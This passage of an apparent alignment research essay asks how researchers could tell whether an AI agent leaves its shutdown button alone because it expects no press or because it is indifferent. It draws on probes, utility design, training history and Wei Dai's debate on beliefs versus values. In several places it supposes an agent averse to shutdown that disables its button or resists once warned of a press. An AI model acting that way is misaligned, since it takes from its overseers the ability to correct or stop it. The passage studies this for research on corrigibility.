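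Researchers would have better evidence of a belief if they could change the internal state that the probe reads and see the effects that a changed belief should have. Suppose they increase what seems to be a model's estimate of the probability that its shutdown button will be pressed. If they have changed a belief, the model should predict a press more often and move urgent work to a machine that nobody will switch off. If the model is averse to shutdown, it should also become more likely to disable the button. If the researchers have changed a value instead, the model should treat a press differently but not predict one more often.

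A successful probe would be especially useful with an indifferent agent, because it could find the belief that how the agent treats its shutdown button never reveals. Researchers could confirm that the agent holds this belief by checking its forecasts and its decisions about other programs.

### Knowing how the utility was built

The builders of Soares and colleagues' agent would not need to infer its values, because they would have written its utility function. They could see from the compensating term why it leaves the button alone. They could also read the program to find the probability the agent assigns to a press, since it has to represent what might happen with and without one. This evidence is conclusive only if the program maximizes the formula as written and the agent has not changed the formula since.

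Developers of a trained network know less. They know the reward it received, but that reward depended on what the network did, not why. If nobody presses the shutdown button during training, an indifferent network and one that expects no press will take the same actions and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either one.

The training history can still make one explanation more plausible than another. Suppose the button was pressed often in training, and the network learned to predict the presses accurately and could have prevented them with little loss to its work. If it never prevented one, ignorance would be a poor explanation, though the network might have been deferring to its operators or following a rule against touching the button. If training never included a press, a false belief would remain a serious possibility.

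### Are there separate beliefs and values to find?

All these methods assume that an agent has separate beliefs and values. Some decision theorists work only with the products of probability and value, which are enough to predict much of the behavior that economists study. Baccelli considers this unsatisfactory because it leaves beliefs unidentified, but that objection fails if the agent has no separate beliefs to identify.

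Wei Dai raises this possibility in a blog post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* He cites Vladimir Nesov's observation that preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit two probability functions, which can be mixed until it is unclear which represents beliefs and which represents values. A commenter concludes that the choice of representation is only a matter of interpretation, because it does not affect behavior.

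Dai replies that the choice matters if somebody is going to act on it. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an idealized humanity wanted, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones. Such an AI would treat people's values with much more respect than their beliefs, so it would have to know which parts of their preferences were beliefs. Developers with a shutdown button face a similar decision. They could correct an agent's false belief by giving it information. If the agent disliked shutdown, they would have to change its goals, and telling it about upcoming button presses might only prompt it to resist.

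Another exchange under the post concerns a dog that is poked with a hot poker whenever it barks. One commenter says that the dog has learned that barking leads to pain and dislikes pain as much as ever. Another suggests that the poker just weakens the connections in the dog's brain that cause barking. On that account, the dog has no belief about pokers and no separate value, only connection strengths. The first commenter answers that nobody expects to find a utility function by cutting open an animal, and that describing the animal in terms of beliefs and values can still help predict its behavior.

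A stronger position treats the split as a fact about how an agent works. If the dog has a separate belief about the poker, then convincing it that the poker is gone should make it bark again at once. If it has only weaker connections, it may need to relearn barking through practice. The two dogs behave alike while the poker is there, but they store what they have learned differently. Dai suggests that a mind might keep beliefs separate because it would then have to update only one part of its preferences as evidence came in, and could share what it knew with others whose values differed.

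Whether trained networks do this is an open empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject within the same network. Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case could account for a model's probability judgments and its decisions under many different payoffs. A separate belief would produce this pattern, so the finding is good evidence that capable models have something like beliefs about kidney disease. But a model might have no such belief about its own shutdown button. If training had taught it only to ignore the button whenever it saw one, it would be like the dog with weaker connections. Researchers could still discover what would make it touch the button, but there would be no fact about whether it had left the button alone because it expected no press or because it did not mind one.
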